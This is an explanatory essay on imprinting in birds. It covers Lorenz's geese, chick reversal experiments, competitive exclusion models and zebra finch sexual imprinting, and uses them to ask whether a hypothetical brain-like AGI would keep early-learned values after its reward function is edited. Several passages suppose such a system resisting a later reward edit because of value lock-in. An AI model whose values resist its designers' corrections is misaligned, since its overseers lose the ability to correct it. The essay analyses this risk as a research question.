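# Imprinting, critical periods and whether values learned early can be changed by later rewards

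## The claim that early rewards fix later values

Imprinting is a kind of early learning in which a young animal comes to direct its social behaviour at one object or class of objects, normally its parent. It is easiest to see in geese, ducks and chickens, which can walk soon after hatching and will follow a conspicuous moving object, usually their mother in the wild. A gosling that hatches in an incubator and meets people first will follow people. Ethologists, the biologists who study animal behaviour, call this filial imprinting. Sexual imprinting is the early learning, from parents or nestmates, of what a mate should look, sound or smell like.

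Bird keepers knew about imprinting centuries before scientists described it. *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*, by Chamberlain, Kacelnik and colleagues, cites a passage in Thomas More's *Utopia* of 1516 and dates the first scientific description to 1873, when Douglas Spalding reported that chicks follow the first moving object they see. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz made imprinting famous. He called it *Prägung* in *Der Kumpan in der Umwelt des Vogels* (1935), and two years later he proposed the English word "imprinting" in *The Companion in the Bird's World*, a summary he wrote for American ornithologists.

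Lorenz's account is relevant to whether an animal, or a machine that learns as animals do, keeps the values it acquired early when later rewards reinforce different ones.

### Lorenz's birds

Lorenz held that a young bird needs no food, warmth or other reward to imprint, and that it can imprint only during a definite and often very short period. For the young partridge, he put this period at a few hours, starting while the chick is still drying off and ending before it can stand. He considered the result "totally irreversible", unlike ordinary learned associations, which he thought an animal can always undo to some extent.

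Lorenz's evidence came from a few birds that he or his colleagues knew well. In 1936 he kept a greylag gosling away from other geese for over a week, until it reliably followed people, and then gave it to a turkey hen. The gosling used the hen for warmth and followed her for two weeks, as long as Lorenz was out of sight. Three times he walked near the two birds for about a minute, and each time the gosling left the hen and followed him. Once it needed less warming, it left her for good and hung around Lorenz's front door, waiting for a person to come out. Two weeks of being rewarded with warmth had not changed its preference for people.

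Portielje, of the Amsterdam zoo, raised a male South American bittern that courted people when it matured. It refused a female at first, but accepted her after a long time alone with her and reared several broods. Even then, Portielje had to limit his visits, because when he appeared the male would drive the female off the nest and invite him to sit on the eggs. The bird had reproduced successfully with its own species and had never completed any part of reproduction with a human. Lorenz concluded that successfully performing a behaviour has nothing to do with how a bird acquires the object of that behaviour.

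An animal can also acquire the object of a behaviour long before it shows the behaviour. A pair of Lorenz's greylags hatched some Muscovy duck eggs. The young Muscovies ignored geese from their seventh week and lived normally with other Muscovies. Ten months later, when the only drake among them began to show sexual behaviour, he pursued greylag geese of both sexes.

These are observations of single animals without controls, and they don't show that imprinting is "totally irreversible". The gosling did follow the turkey and the bittern did breed with the female, but each still preferred its first object whenever that object was present. Neither Lorenz nor Portielje had systematically tried to change this preference. Later experimenters tried with chicks and often succeeded. Birkhead and Schulze-Hagen (2024) write in *A new foundation for the study of bird behaviour* that other researchers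 soon superseded most of the concepts in the 1935 paper, though the nomination for Lorenz's 1973 Nobel Prize still described imprinting in terms of a critical period and irreversible behaviour.

### Critical and sensitive periods

Lorenz compared imprinting to a process that the embryologist Hans Spemann and his school had described in frog embryos. If an experimenter moves tissue to another part of the embryo early enough, it develops to suit its new place, but after a certain stage it develops to suit the place it came from, and the animal is deformed. By this comparison, outside influences can shape a young bird's social instincts for a while, after which they are fixed.

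A critical period, in the strict sense, has sharp limits, and experience outside them is supposed to have no lasting effect. A sensitive period is a stage of development when a given experience has more effect than at other stages. This second definition leaves open how sharply the effect falls off and whether it ever reaches zero. *Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) credits the ethologists Robert Hinde and Patrick Bateson with proposing "sensitive" in place of "critical", and includes evidence that favours the change. In 1959 Eckhard Hess reported that ducklings' responsiveness to a conspicuous object peaked about 15 hours after hatching and had almost disappeared by 30 hours. In 1970 Smith and Nott used an object that moved and made sounds, and got domestic chicks to start following it as late as ten days after hatching.

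Bateson (2017), in *Imprinting and Attachment*, argues that maturation helps to start the imprinting period but experience ends it. He rejects the older picture of a window that opens and then closes. Once a chick can tell familiar objects from strange ones, it avoids the strange ones and so shows no sign of coming to prefer them. If someone keeps the chick in contact with a strange object, its avoidance can fade and it can form a new preference.

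A critical period that ends on a developmental clock would appear in an artificial learner only if somebody built in something that acts like the clock, but one that ends because the learner has learned something might appear without anyone intending it.

### Rewards and values in a brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI that could do the full range of intelligent things people do. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, works on one possible kind, which he calls brain-like AGI. It would learn within its own lifetime by model-based reinforcement learning, as he argues the brain does. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from a signal that scores how things are going. A model-based learner also builds a predictive model of its world and uses it to judge plans before acting on them. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI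 Safety"* (2026), Byrnes contrasts it with present-day language models, whose abilities he attributes overwhelmingly to imitation.

The reward function in such a system is the fixed rule that scores what is happening now. In animals it consists of the innate drives, under which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Byrnes locates it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. In a brain-like AGI it would be code that the programmers could write however they liked.

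From here on, "learned values" means the value function, which is the learned estimate of how good a situation, an object or a plan is. In *Two subsystems*, the third post of his series, Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt. The brainstem has no concept of debt, so no innate drive can be about it. The wish arises when a person learns what debt is and how it connects to things the innate drives score.

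The two are separate, but learning ties one to the other. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* contains Byrnes's picture of a demon who keeps adjusting an agent's desires until they match the reward function. The textbook form of the demon's job is a rule called temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the learner's current situation, and s′ (read "s prime") is the next one. V(s) is the learner's current estimate of how good s is, and V(s′) is its estimate for s′. The reward r is what the reward function gives for the move from s to s′. Gamma, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts relative to the present. Alpha, α, also between 0 and 1, is the learning rate, which sets how far the estimate moves in one update. The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the one on the left.

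The part in brackets measures surprise. It is the reward received plus the discounted estimate of later rewards, minus what the learner had expected. V(s) rises when the result is better than expected and falls when it is worse. With repetition over many situations, V approaches the discounted sum of the rewards that tend to follow each one.

A brain-like AGI would need something more elaborate than this simple rule. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes likens it to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one component chooses actions and another evaluates them, with a value function that tracks several quantities at once. But the simple rule is enough to show how later rewards can work against a value learned early.

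If a situation has always brought a reward of 1 and nothing good or bad follows it, V(s) settles at 1. If the designers then change the reward function so that the same situation brings 0, each visit with α at 0.1 multiplies the estimate by 0.9, no matter how early it was learned. After ten visits it is about 0.35, and after twenty-two it is below 0.1.

So if early values do get stuck, the cause must be something this calculation leaves out. The learning rate might drop with age until later surprises hardly change V. The learner might avoid the situations where it would discover that the rewards have changed, so the update never happens. Or early experience might have shaped r itself, so that the reward now depends on how the world compares with a memory, and V tracks that reward accurately.

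### Reward edits and three strengths of lock-in

A reward edit is a change to the reward function after learning has begun. Designers might make one because the system has learned to pursue the wrong goal, or because they have reconsidered what it should pursue. The edit works only if the value function changes to match the new reward function.

Lock-in is the persistence of an early preference despite later experience, but people who argue about it often mean different things. According to Bolhuis, the psychologist Julian Jaynes distinguished two meanings of "irreversible" in 1956. It could mean that a chick, once attached, will never direct its social behaviour at anything else, or only that it will not forget the first object even when it attaches to another.

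Lock-in can be graded as weak, moderate or strong. Under weak lock-in, the learner remembers its first preference, and that preference can return. Under moderate lock-in, ordinary later experience does not change the preference, though some unusual treatment might. Under strong lock-in, no later experience changes it. Lorenz claimed strong lock-in. His gosling and Portielje's bittern are evidence for moderate lock-in at most, because nobody tried to change their preferences with anything beyond a new companion and some time.

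If lock-in is weak, a reward edit would appear to succeed, but the old value could resurface later. If it is moderate, the system would carry on as before after the edit, but designers might still find a training regime that made it work. If it is strong, designers would need to get the first reward function right.

### Two pictures of a learner growing up

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes describes two pictures of human development as reinforcement learning (RL). In "RL with continuous learning", people keep settling into whatever patterns of thought and behaviour best satisfy their innate reward function among the people around them, first with parents, then with friends, then as adults in society. In "RL learn-then-get-stuck", children pick up their patterns early and keep them for life no matter what. Byrnes thinks the first is mainly right for people, based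 on evidence about heredity and cultural change. He allows some exceptions, since childhood phobias sometimes last into adulthood and childhood regional accents certainly do.

### The argument from biology

Someone who expects a brain-like AGI to learn and then get stuck can appeal to the animals. The argument needs three premises:

1. Some early preferences resist later change.
2. Reward shaped those preferences.
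3. Whatever makes them resist would also be present in a brain-like AGI.

If all three hold, editing the reward function after the system's values have formed may leave those values unchanged.

The most famous example does not fit the second premise well. If Lorenz was right that imprinting needs no reinforcement, then reward never trained the gosling's preference, so a gosling that ignores the turkey's warmth does not show a reward-trained value resisting new rewards. Bolhuis claims more narrowly that imprinting needs no *conventional* reinforcement, such as food or warmth, so the sight of the object could itself be rewarding. The gosling is evidence of a different problem in each case. A value that outlasts its reward is a problem for every kind of reward edit, while an early memory that has become part of the reward is a problem only if the designers' edit leaves the memory in place.

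The bird cases also differ from the machine case in what was changed. Lorenz changed his gosling's company but not its drives, whereas a reward edit changes the scoring and can leave the surroundings the same. The Muscovy drake is the closest natural equivalent to a reward edit, because a new drive appeared at ten months and was directed at an object the bird had met as a duckling. This is suggestive, but because the drive was new, it had no earlier object to give up.

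Designers might build in lock-in on purpose, which complicates the third premise. An AGI whose desires track its reward function too closely may exploit mistakes in that function. For this reason, Byrnes (2025), in *The perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, considers limiting some later updates to the system's desires, but warns that its final values would then depend on the order in which it happened to learn things. Such a system could resist a later edit even if no animal's preferences had ever become fixed.

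Each premise therefore needs its own test. The first is that early preferences resist change. Chicks are the place to start, because experimenters have repeatedly imprinted them on one object and then tried to shift their preference to another.

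## How chicks attach to a parent and how the attachment can be reversed

### The imprinting experiment

A laboratory chick hatches in darkness and stays there for about a day, so that it has seen nothing it could become attached to. An experimenter then puts it in front of a conspicuous object, usually for an hour or two. Researchers call this training. The chick goes back to a dark incubator, and hours or days later the experimenter gives it a choice between the training object and one it has never seen.

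Chicks can attach to objects that don't look like a hen. Many experiments use a rotating red box or blue cylinder with a lamp inside. Others use a rotating stuffed jungle fowl, the wild ancestor of the domestic chicken. Bolhuis reports that movement and sound make an object more effective, and that red and blue attract chicks more than yellow and green. In one study, ducklings followed objects larger than a matchbox and pecked at smaller ones. Some experimenters found that chicks and ducklings took longer to reach the same level of preference for a stuffed bird than for an artificial object.

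Following doesn't show imprinting on its own, because a newly hatched chick approaches almost anything conspicuous. Experimenters have to measure a preference instead. McCabe (2026), in *Filial Imprinting*, gives the usual measure, the preference score:

preference score = 100 × (approach to the familiar object) ÷ (total approach to both objects)

A chick that approaches only the familiar object scores 100, and one that approaches only the novel object scores 0. A score of 50 means the chick showed no preference, because it approached both objects equally or approached neither.

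Chicks also have preferences before any training, and these can distort the score. Bateson and Jaeckel trained some chicks with a flashing red light and others with a yellow one. Both groups came to prefer their own light, but the red group did so more strongly, and untrained chicks slightly preferred red. Experimenters deal with this by choosing two objects that attract chicks about equally and training half the chicks on each, or by testing each chick first and training it on the object it likes less. Nicol and McCabe used the second method in 2014, and the average score for the less-liked object rose from 39.8 before training to 73.0 after.

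A short exposure can even make chicks prefer something unfamiliar. Jackson and Bateson trained chicks with a red or a yellow stimulus and then let them press a pedal to see either colour. After 15 minutes of training, the chicks worked to see the unfamiliar colour, but after an hour they chose the familiar one. Bateson points out that a chick can't predict its mother's back view from her front view, so a preference for slight novelty could help it learn what she looks like from every side.

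### Where the chick's brain stores the memory

The memory depends on a small region in the roof of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. In 1979 Gabriel Horn and colleagues measured how much RNA different parts of the forebrain made while chicks were imprinting. RNA production rose in the IMM by an amount that depended on how much the chick had learned. According to McCabe, this could not be explained by what the chicks saw, how much they moved or how excited they were.

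In later experiments, chicks did not imprint if experimenters removed the IMM on both sides before training or injected it with a drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which are molecules on nerve cells that many kinds of learning require. The experimenters detected no other effect of either treatment on behaviour. In another experiment, McCabe and colleagues stimulated the IMM with either 1.5 or 4.5 electrical pulses a second, for five hours in total. The chicks then approached a light flashing at the rate of the pulses they had received. Stimulating two visual areas of the forebrain did not have this effect. So an artificial signal in the IMM can, at least crudely, substitute for seeing something.

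Recordings from the IMM a day after training are consistent with this. More sites responded to the training object than in untrained chicks, while the response to the alternative object had not changed.

The memory of the object is also stored outside the IMM. If an experimenter removes the right IMM shortly after training, the chick depends on the left one to recognise its object a day later. If the experimenter removes the left IMM first, the right one can pass the memory on to another part of the brain, and the chick can then recognise its object even after the right IMM is removed too. Researchers have suggested several locations for this second store, but nobody has confirmed one. Because there is more than one store, a chick could change its behaviour while a record of its first object survives, and the reversal experiments suggest that this does happen.

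### Replacing the first object

In experiments published in 1967 and 1968, Salzen and Meyer hung a green or blue ball in each chick's home cage for three days. In a choice test, the chicks preferred the ball they knew. Salzen and Meyer then replaced it with the other ball for three more days and tested the chicks again. This time the chicks preferred the second ball. They had received no other unusual treatment.

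Cherfas and Scott repeated the experiment in 1981 and got the same reversal. But after three days in isolation, the chicks preferred the first ball again, which Salzen and Meyer had not seen. McCabe (2019) explains in *Visual Imprinting in Birds* that this result was ambiguous, because the chicks might still have remembered their first ball, or they might have forgotten both balls and returned to a bias towards one colour that they had before training.

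In a 1987 study by Kent, chicks that spent three days with a live hen preferred her to a strange hen. After three days with a second hen, they preferred the second. This shows that chicks can also transfer an attachment from one live hen to another. The first attachment may not have been very strong, however, because Kent found that chicks lost their preference for the familiar hen after four hours away from her.

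Bolhuis and Bateson (1990) added a third stage. Chicks spent three days with a blue or a yellow cylinder, three days with the cylinder of the other colour, and then three days with both. After the second stage they usually preferred the second cylinder. During the third stage their preference moved back towards the first, but stopped at about 50, where they favoured neither. Bolhuis and Bateson then used two objects that differed in shape and pattern as well as colour. These chicks ended the third stage with a significant preference for the first object, whichever of the two it was, so a colour bias could not explain the result. The chicks must have remembered their first object through three days without it, and the memory influenced them again when they had a choice.

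In psychology, a primacy effect is an advantage for whatever came first. In chicks, this effect doesn't stop further learning. McCabe notes that a chick that has already transferred its attachment once can still imprint on a third object.

More time with the first companion may make a preference harder to reverse. Hindman (1981) housed chicks with either another chick or a guinea pig for three weeks, then gave them the other companion. The switch weakened their original preference significantly but did not reverse it. Bolhuis suggests that the long first exposure prevented a reversal. Hindman's chicks were also much older at the switch than Salzen and Meyer's, so age could have contributed.

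### Equal scores, unequal durability

The preference score shows which object a chick prefers, but it may not show how easily that preference will change. McCabe (2026) describes an experiment that separated the two. Chicks trained with a red box or a blue cylinder for either 15 or 60 minutes while the experimenters played a recording of a hen's maternal call, which makes visual imprinting more effective. The next day, half the chicks in each group saw the object new to them, without the call. All the chicks then took a choice test in silence.

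Among chicks that had not seen the new object, those with 15 minutes of training scored about as high as those with 60. The box and the cylinder are powerful stimuli and look very different from each other, which is probably why 15 minutes was enough here but not in the pedal experiment. Seeing the new object lowered the scores less in chicks that had trained for 60 minutes, so the extra training had an effect that the first test could not detect.

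The simple learning rule from the previous section does not produce this result. Suppose two learners have both reached the correct estimate for some situation, and one then visits it a hundred more times. The extra visits bring no surprise, so the two estimates stay equal, and a later change in the reward would shift both at the same pace. Extra training makes a difference only if the rule contains something more, such as a learning rate that falls with experience. Designers of artificial learners often lower the learning rate over time to keep estimates from jumping about, so a brain-like AGI could easily have this property. If it did, testing its current preferences would not show how much retraining it would take to change them.

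In chicks, some of the durability comes from consolidation, which stabilises a preference after it is acquired and needs sleep at the right time. Jackson and colleagues (2008) trained chicks on the red box for two one-hour periods. From the fifth to the eleventh hour after training began, one group rested in the dark while the other stood in running wheels that turned for one minute at a random moment in every half-hour, which prevented sustained sleep. The groups then swapped treatments for six hours. At the end, the chicks that had rested first had an average preference score of 84.8, and those that had rested second scored 56.2, close to no preference. Both groups had the same training and the same amount of disturbance, so the timing of the rest made the difference.

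The recordings showed the same difference between the groups. In the chicks that rested first, the response of IMM neurons to the red box roughly doubled, while in the other group it fell back to about its starting level. In a later experiment, Nicol and McCabe passed a weak alternating current through electrodes in the skull during the first three hours of disturbance. Those chicks kept an average score of 73.2 in later tests, while disturbed chicks without the current fell to 64.1.

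### Why some first attachments are harder to replace

Boakes and Panter (1985) came to the opposite conclusion from Salzen and Meyer, at least for live hens. They let some chicks spend their first two days with a live hen and others with a moving toy windmill. Both companions could quieten a chick's distress calls, so both groups had formed an attachment. All the chicks then spent three days with a moving cup. The windmill group became attached to the cup, but the hen group did not. Boakes and Panter suggested that imprinting on a live hen is irreversible.

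Unlike a windmill, a live hen is warm and responds to the chick. Bolhuis and Trooster (1988) removed these differences by using a stuffed jungle fowl and a red box, which attracted chicks about equally. They trained day-old chicks on one object and gave them a choice test, then trained them on the other the next day and tested them again. Chicks trained first on the box changed their preference significantly after training on the fowl, but chicks trained first on the fowl kept theirs after training on the box. This held even where the box group had scored higher than the fowl group in the first test, so a stronger initial preference alone doesn't explain the fowl's advantage.

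Bolhuis and his colleagues favour the explanation that two processes affect the chick's choice: imprinting, which can attach the chick to a box as readily as to a bird, and a predisposition, which is a bias towards certain stimuli that does not come from experience of them. In 1985 Johnson, Bolhuis and Horn trained day-old chicks on the fowl or the box, or simply exposed them to white light, and tested them 2 or 24 hours later. At 24 hours the preferences of all three groups had shifted towards the fowl, including those of the chicks trained on the box, but the difference that training had made between the groups stayed the same. The bias seems to have developed alongside the learned preference and added to it.

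The bias is towards things with a head and neck. Johnson and Horn (1988) gave dark-reared chicks a choice between a whole stuffed jungle fowl and versions taken apart to different degrees. The chicks preferred the whole bird only when the alternative had no recognisable jungle fowl features, such as small pieces of skin stuck on a box. A head and neck alone attracted the chicks as much as the whole bird did, and so did a stuffed duck and a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

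The predisposition needs some stimulation to appear, but almost any kind will do. Chicks that spent two one-hour sessions in a running wheel in the dark developed it a day later, though they had seen nothing, while chicks that stayed quietly in the incubator did not. Running in the wheel had this effect only between about 20 and 40 hours after hatching. Chicks that had already developed the predisposition could still learn the features of a red box, so it doesn't stop them from learning about other things.

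Brain lesions also affect the two processes differently. Removing the IMM eliminated chicks' learned preferences for boxes and cylinders, but only partly affected their preference for a stuffed fowl. The remaining preference presumably came from the predisposition.

If the head-and-neck bias protects a first attachment, it should give no protection against a second object that also has a head and neck. As predicted, Kent's chicks moved from one live hen to another, so attachment to a living hen is not in itself irreversible. Boakes and Panter's chicks refused a moving cup, which has no head or neck to engage the bias.

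Neither Boakes and Panter nor Bolhuis and Trooster exposed chicks to the second object for longer than three days, so their results support moderate lock-in at most. They also give little support to the idea that a learned value becomes fixed, because in the fowl-trained chicks an innate bias continued to favour the same object as the learned preference. The nearest equivalent in a brain-like AGI would be a permanent term in the reward function that favours the first thing the system learned to value. Designers could remove that term if they wanted to change the value, whereas experimenters can't remove a chick's innate bias by changing what it is exposed to.

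### Bateson's competitive exclusion model

Patrick Bateson proposed a model, which he called competitive exclusion, to try to explain why chicks in these experiments can change their preference, why the old preference can come back, and why longer training makes a preference harder to change. In the model, a recognition system with a large capacity stores what objects look like, and an executive system with a limited capacity controls what the chick does, including whether it approaches something.

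When one of Salzen and Meyer's chicks looks at a green ball, its recognition system stores a representation of the ball, and links grow from that representation to the executive system. Each link takes up, or in Bateson's term captures, some of the executive system's capacity. Links from another representation can't take over the captured part, and with more exposure the green ball's links capture more. If someone then adds a blue ball, the chick can learn what it looks like but has little capacity left to act on it.

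Links also weaken when the chick doesn't use them. If the experimenter removes the green ball, its links weaken and free some capacity, which the blue ball's links can capture. The chick then prefers the blue ball. But it still has a stored representation of the green ball, and the old links can re-form if it sees that ball again. *Is imprinting such a special case?* (1990) also attributes the sensitive period to capture, so the model does not need a separate timing mechanism to end it.

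The model therefore predicts that a chick that has spent long enough with an attractive object will be hard to shift to another, and that under some conditions an abandoned preference will return. Hindman's results with three-week companions fit the first prediction, and what Bolhuis and Bateson's chicks did once both objects were available fits the second. Cherfas and Scott's results are harder for the model to explain. Their chicks saw neither ball during isolation, so both sets of links should have weakened, and the chicks could return to the first ball only if its links lasted longer or re-formed more easily.

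The model also implies that a familiar object should hinder attachment to a new one beside it. Van Kampen and de Vos (1995), in *A Study of Blocking and Overshadowing in Filial Imprinting*, tested this with 59 junglefowl chicks. Each chick lived with a blue, red or yellow object for a week, and then with the blue and red objects together for a second week. An earlier experiment of this kind had placed the two objects about 20 centimetres apart. Van Kampen suspected that those chicks had faced one object and not noticed the other, so this experiment reduced the gap to 1.6 centimetres.

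Van Kampen and de Vos measured attachment by counting the shrill calls a chick makes when separated from its companion, instead of measuring approach. They divided the number of calls made near an object by the total number made near the object and in an empty cage. A ratio of 0 means the object silenced the chick, and 0.5 means it made no difference. Chicks that had started with the blue object called more beside the red one than the yellow group did, so they had attached less to the red one. In chicks that had started with the red object, the matching effect for the blue one was only borderline. The blue object was the more effective stimulus, which may have helped these chicks attach to it despite their earlier exposure to the red one.

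In a second experiment, chicks lived with both objects from the start. They became attached to both, but less strongly to each than chicks that had lived with that object alone. This fits competition for a limited resource, although van Kampen and de Vos suggest that the links to the executive system may follow the ordinary rules of associative learning. If an animal already expects a reward because of one signal, it learns little about a second signal that arrives with the first, because the second adds no new information. Psychologists call this blocking. The temporal-difference rule also produces blocking if the learner adds up the predictions of everything present. The familiar object then predicts the whole reward, so the surprise is zero and the learner gives the new object no credit.

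A brain-like AGI could therefore show blocking even without a limit on its executive capacity. Blocking protects the first learned value only while the first object is still present and rewarding. Salzen and Meyer removed the first ball, so blocking would not have protected the chicks' attachment to it.

### What a network model of imprinting adds

Bateson and Horn later modelled competitive exclusion with an artificial neural network, which McCabe (2019) describes in detail. Modules in its first layer, the analysis layer, respond to features such as colour, shape and size. They feed a recognition layer, which feeds an executive layer that controls approach. The modules within the recognition layer inhibit one another, and their activity fluctuates at random before any training. When an object first appears, whichever recognition module happens to be most active captures the input and suppresses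 the others.

The learning rule depends only on activity:

- If the modules at both ends of a link are active, the link strengthens.
- If the receiving module is active and the sending one is not, the link weakens.
- If the receiving module is inactive, the link does not change.

This rule does not involve reward. The network also has direct links from analysis to the executive layer that bypass recognition and allow it to express a predisposition. With suitable settings, it reproduces imprinting, the end of the sensitive period and the ability to update a memory when an object gradually changes.

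In their network, Bateson and Horn made the strengthening of links four times as powerful as the weakening. An experiment with chicks gave a way to check that figure. All the chicks trained on an object A for two hours, and some then trained on an object B for three hours. The experimenters then tested their preference for A against either B or C, an object new to all of them. Chicks that had trained on B preferred A less strongly than the others did, even when the alternative was C. The drop in preference against C reflects only the weakening of A's links. The drop against B was larger because it also reflects the strengthening of B's links. From the two drops, the experimenters estimated the ratio of strengthening to weakening at 4.3 to 1. McCabe notes that this estimate rests on several assumptions, including that the network represents the chick's brain reasonably well.

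If the ratio is about right, a chick gains a new attachment several times faster than it loses an old one. Its preference can then reverse while much of the first attachment remains, which would explain why the first preference can return. Some evidence for this comes from neurons in the chick's IMM. Town (2011) imprinted chicks on a box or a cylinder and then housed them with other chicks for nine hours. Their preference for the object weakened. Neurons in the left IMM responded to it less than before, but neurons in the right IMM responded to it more.

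O'Reilly and Johnson built a different network, which also strengthens links between units that are active together. It too becomes less able to learn about new objects once it has learned enough about one. Later training can partly reverse its preference for the first object, which it still recognises afterwards. Both of these small networks have shown weak lock-in, and neither learns from reward.

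Both networks depend on rules that designers of a brain-like AGI might not use. The temporal-difference rule ties values to reward, but it updates the estimate for a situation only when the learner is in that situation. A chick that followed this rule would learn nothing about the green ball during three days with the blue one, so the green ball would keep its full value and the chick might end up liking both. In real chicks, the first preference weakened even though nothing bad happened in the presence of the first ball. An artificial learner could therefore be more conservative than a chick and keep an old value until it had occasion to check it. A model-based learner might avoid this if it could work out the consequences of a change without returning to the old situation.

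### How much lock-in the chicks show

Chicks in several laboratories changed their preference after three days with a second ball or a second hen. Lorenz's claim that imprinting is "totally irreversible" is therefore wrong for filial imprinting in chicks.

Weak lock-in is well supported. The first preference came back in Cherfas and Scott's chicks, and again in Bolhuis and Bateson's, but only when the two objects looked different enough. A chick may treat similar objects, such as a blue cylinder and a yellow one, as partly the same thing. The second exposure would then update the old memory and leave no separate first preference to return to, although nobody has shown that this is the reason.

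Moderate lock-in appears only in particular cases. In one, the first object has a head and neck and the second does not, and the predisposition explains much of the effect. In another, the first exposure is long, as with Hindman's companions. Lorenz's gosling may belong with these, since its first exposure was also long and it kept meeting Lorenz while it lived with the turkey. Salzen and Meyer's chicks had only three days with the first ball and did not see it while they were getting used to the second. The gosling's persistence is therefore compatible with the chicks' flexibility, and the difference may come from how long the first exposure lasted and whether the first companion kept coming back.

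Most of these chicks were also very young when the second object was introduced. Salzen and Meyer's had finished both stages within about a week of hatching, and Bolhuis and Trooster's were two days old. The experiments therefore show that a young chick can change its first attachment, but not whether an adult bird could still change a preference it learned when young.

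## How young birds and mammals learn whom to court

The chicks in the reversal experiments were only days old, but a bird chooses a mate months after it leaves its parents. Ethologists have studied that choice closely in the zebra finch, a small Australian songbird that matures at three to four months and breeds all year in captivity. Zebra finches and Bengalese finches, a domesticated relative from eastern Asia, will usually raise another species' young. Experimenters can therefore move eggs between the two species' nests, a method called cross-fostering, and see which species the young birds court as adults.

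Bolhuis describes sexual and filial imprinting as different processes that may partly overlap. Zebra finch nestlings also hatch helpless and don't follow anyone. So how easily chicks switched from one ball to another is a poor guide to whether a finch will change its choice of mate.

### Preferences that outlasted years of breeding

The ethologist Klaus Immelmann ran the early large experiments. His *The Influence of Early Experience Upon the Development of Social Behavior* reports on 68 zebra finches reared by Bengalese finches and 17 Bengalese finches reared by zebra finches. He isolated the young males once they were independent and, when they matured, gave each one 12 half-hour choices between females of the two species. All of them preferred their foster parents' species, even though females of their own species usually responded strongly and sometimes approached them, while the females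 they courted mostly tried to get away.

Immelmann then tried to change the preference in three groups of zebra finch males with Bengalese foster parents:

- Five males each lived with several zebra finch females and one Bengalese female. All five paired with the Bengalese female and helped to incubate eggs that never hatched. This did not change even when the experiment ran for 16 months.
- Nine males lived for 3 to 34 months among 15 to 50 zebra finches, where they could neither see nor hear a Bengalese finch.
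- Fourteen males each lived in a soundproof chamber with one zebra finch female. Most eventually accepted her and raised young, and they cared for the young as well as any other male would.

Some of the fourteen males stayed with a zebra finch for almost four years and raised up to nine broods. When Immelmann let the males in the second and third groups choose again, they still preferred Bengalese females.

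This is much stronger evidence of lock-in than Lorenz had from his gosling. But a choice test measures only which species a male values more. A male that met no Bengalese females for years could have kept his old estimate of their value, as a temporal-difference learner would, while learning to value zebra finch females highly too. This explanation fits the five males in the first group less well because they lived with both species, although they ignored or attacked the zebra finch females and so learned little about them.

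Immelmann also looked for the age at which the preference becomes fixed. He moved 14 other males from their Bengalese foster parents to aviaries of zebra finches at various ages before they matured. The seven he moved on or after day 40 all preferred Bengalese females as adults. Of the seven he moved earlier, two courted only zebra finches and five courted both species. He concluded that the preference can change until about day 40, but that living or breeding with zebra finches cannot change it after that.

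In one experiment, Immelmann let zebra finches raise their own young for a while, then moved the nestlings to Bengalese finches. Males he moved before day 15 courted Bengalese females, and males he moved after day 20 courted only zebra finches. Zebra finches stay in the nest for about three weeks, so the males moved later had learned what a mate should look like before they could leave it.

### How a choice test can fix a preference

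Before pairing males with zebra finches in his breeding experiments, Immelmann ran choice tests to establish which females they preferred, so all of the males had already courted Bengalese females. Immelmann, Pröve and colleagues (1991), in *Influence of adult courtship experience on the development of sexual preferences*, found that this earlier courtship made a large difference.

Experimenters had Bengalese finches rear zebra finch males until day 35, 40 or 50, then isolated the males until day 100. About half the males took two choice tests before spending seven months breeding with a zebra finch female, and the rest bred without being tested first. Breeding changed the preferences of the untested males, but the earlier tests suppressed this change in the others. The results were the same two weeks after the breeding period and 7 to 12 months later, so the new preferences lasted.

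Bischof and Clayton (1991) report in *Stabilization of Sexual Preferences by Sexual Experience in Male Zebra Finches* that more than half the males that courted during two 20-minute tests kept their first preference. For those males, the 40 minutes of courtship had more effect than seven months of breeding.

Kruijt and Meeuwissen reported similar experiments in the same year. Males' preferences changed for at least a year after long exposure to a female of the species they had not preferred. But three half-hour meetings with a Bengalese female before this exposure prevented the change.

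Both groups proposed that sexual imprinting has two stages. In the first, acquisition, the young bird learns what its parents look like. In the second, consolidation, its first courtship links that memory to sexual behaviour and makes the resulting preference stable. Until then, experience with a different partner can at least partly replace the preference.

### Which female comes first

The males in these experiments had spent far longer with the zebra finch female than with the Bengalese female, which may have affected the results. It was also unclear whether the first courtship mattered or whether any later meeting with the foster species would have had the same effect. Bischof and Clayton therefore gave males equal time with each female and varied the order.

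Zebra finches reared some of the males and Bengalese finches reared the others. The experimenters isolated every male from day 40 to day 100. Each male then lived for a week with a female of one species, spent three days alone, and lived for a week with a female of the other species. After another week alone, he took three 20-minute tests in which he could sing to an unfamiliar female of either species. His preference score was the share of his song phrases he directed at the zebra finch rather than the Bengalese finch.

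| Reared by | First female | Second female | Mean preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 0.96 |
| Zebra finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 1.00 |
| Bengalese finches | Zebra finch | Bengalese finch | 0.48 |
| Bengalese finches | Bengalese finch | Zebra finch | 0.15 |

Order mattered only for the males with Bengalese foster parents. If they met a Bengalese female first, a week with a zebra finch afterwards had little effect. If they met a zebra finch first, their average score was near the middle, but only two of the ten had no clear preference. Four preferred zebra finches and four preferred Bengalese finches.

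Zebra finch males reared by their own species kept preferring zebra finch females even when they met a Bengalese finch female first, although some also courted Bengalese females. So a male's first courtship doesn't always determine his preference. Bischof and Clayton suggest that a bias towards the bird's own species makes some early preferences more stable than others, much as a chick's bias towards heads and necks protects its attachment to a hen.

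To find out why males with the same history ended up so different, Bischof and Clayton repeated the condition with the most varied results, using eleven new males, and watched them in the nest and with the females. In each of the four clutches with more than one male, the brother that begged more from his Bengalese foster parents, and got more food from them, later had the stronger preference for Bengalese females. This pattern did not appear when they compared all the males regardless of clutch.

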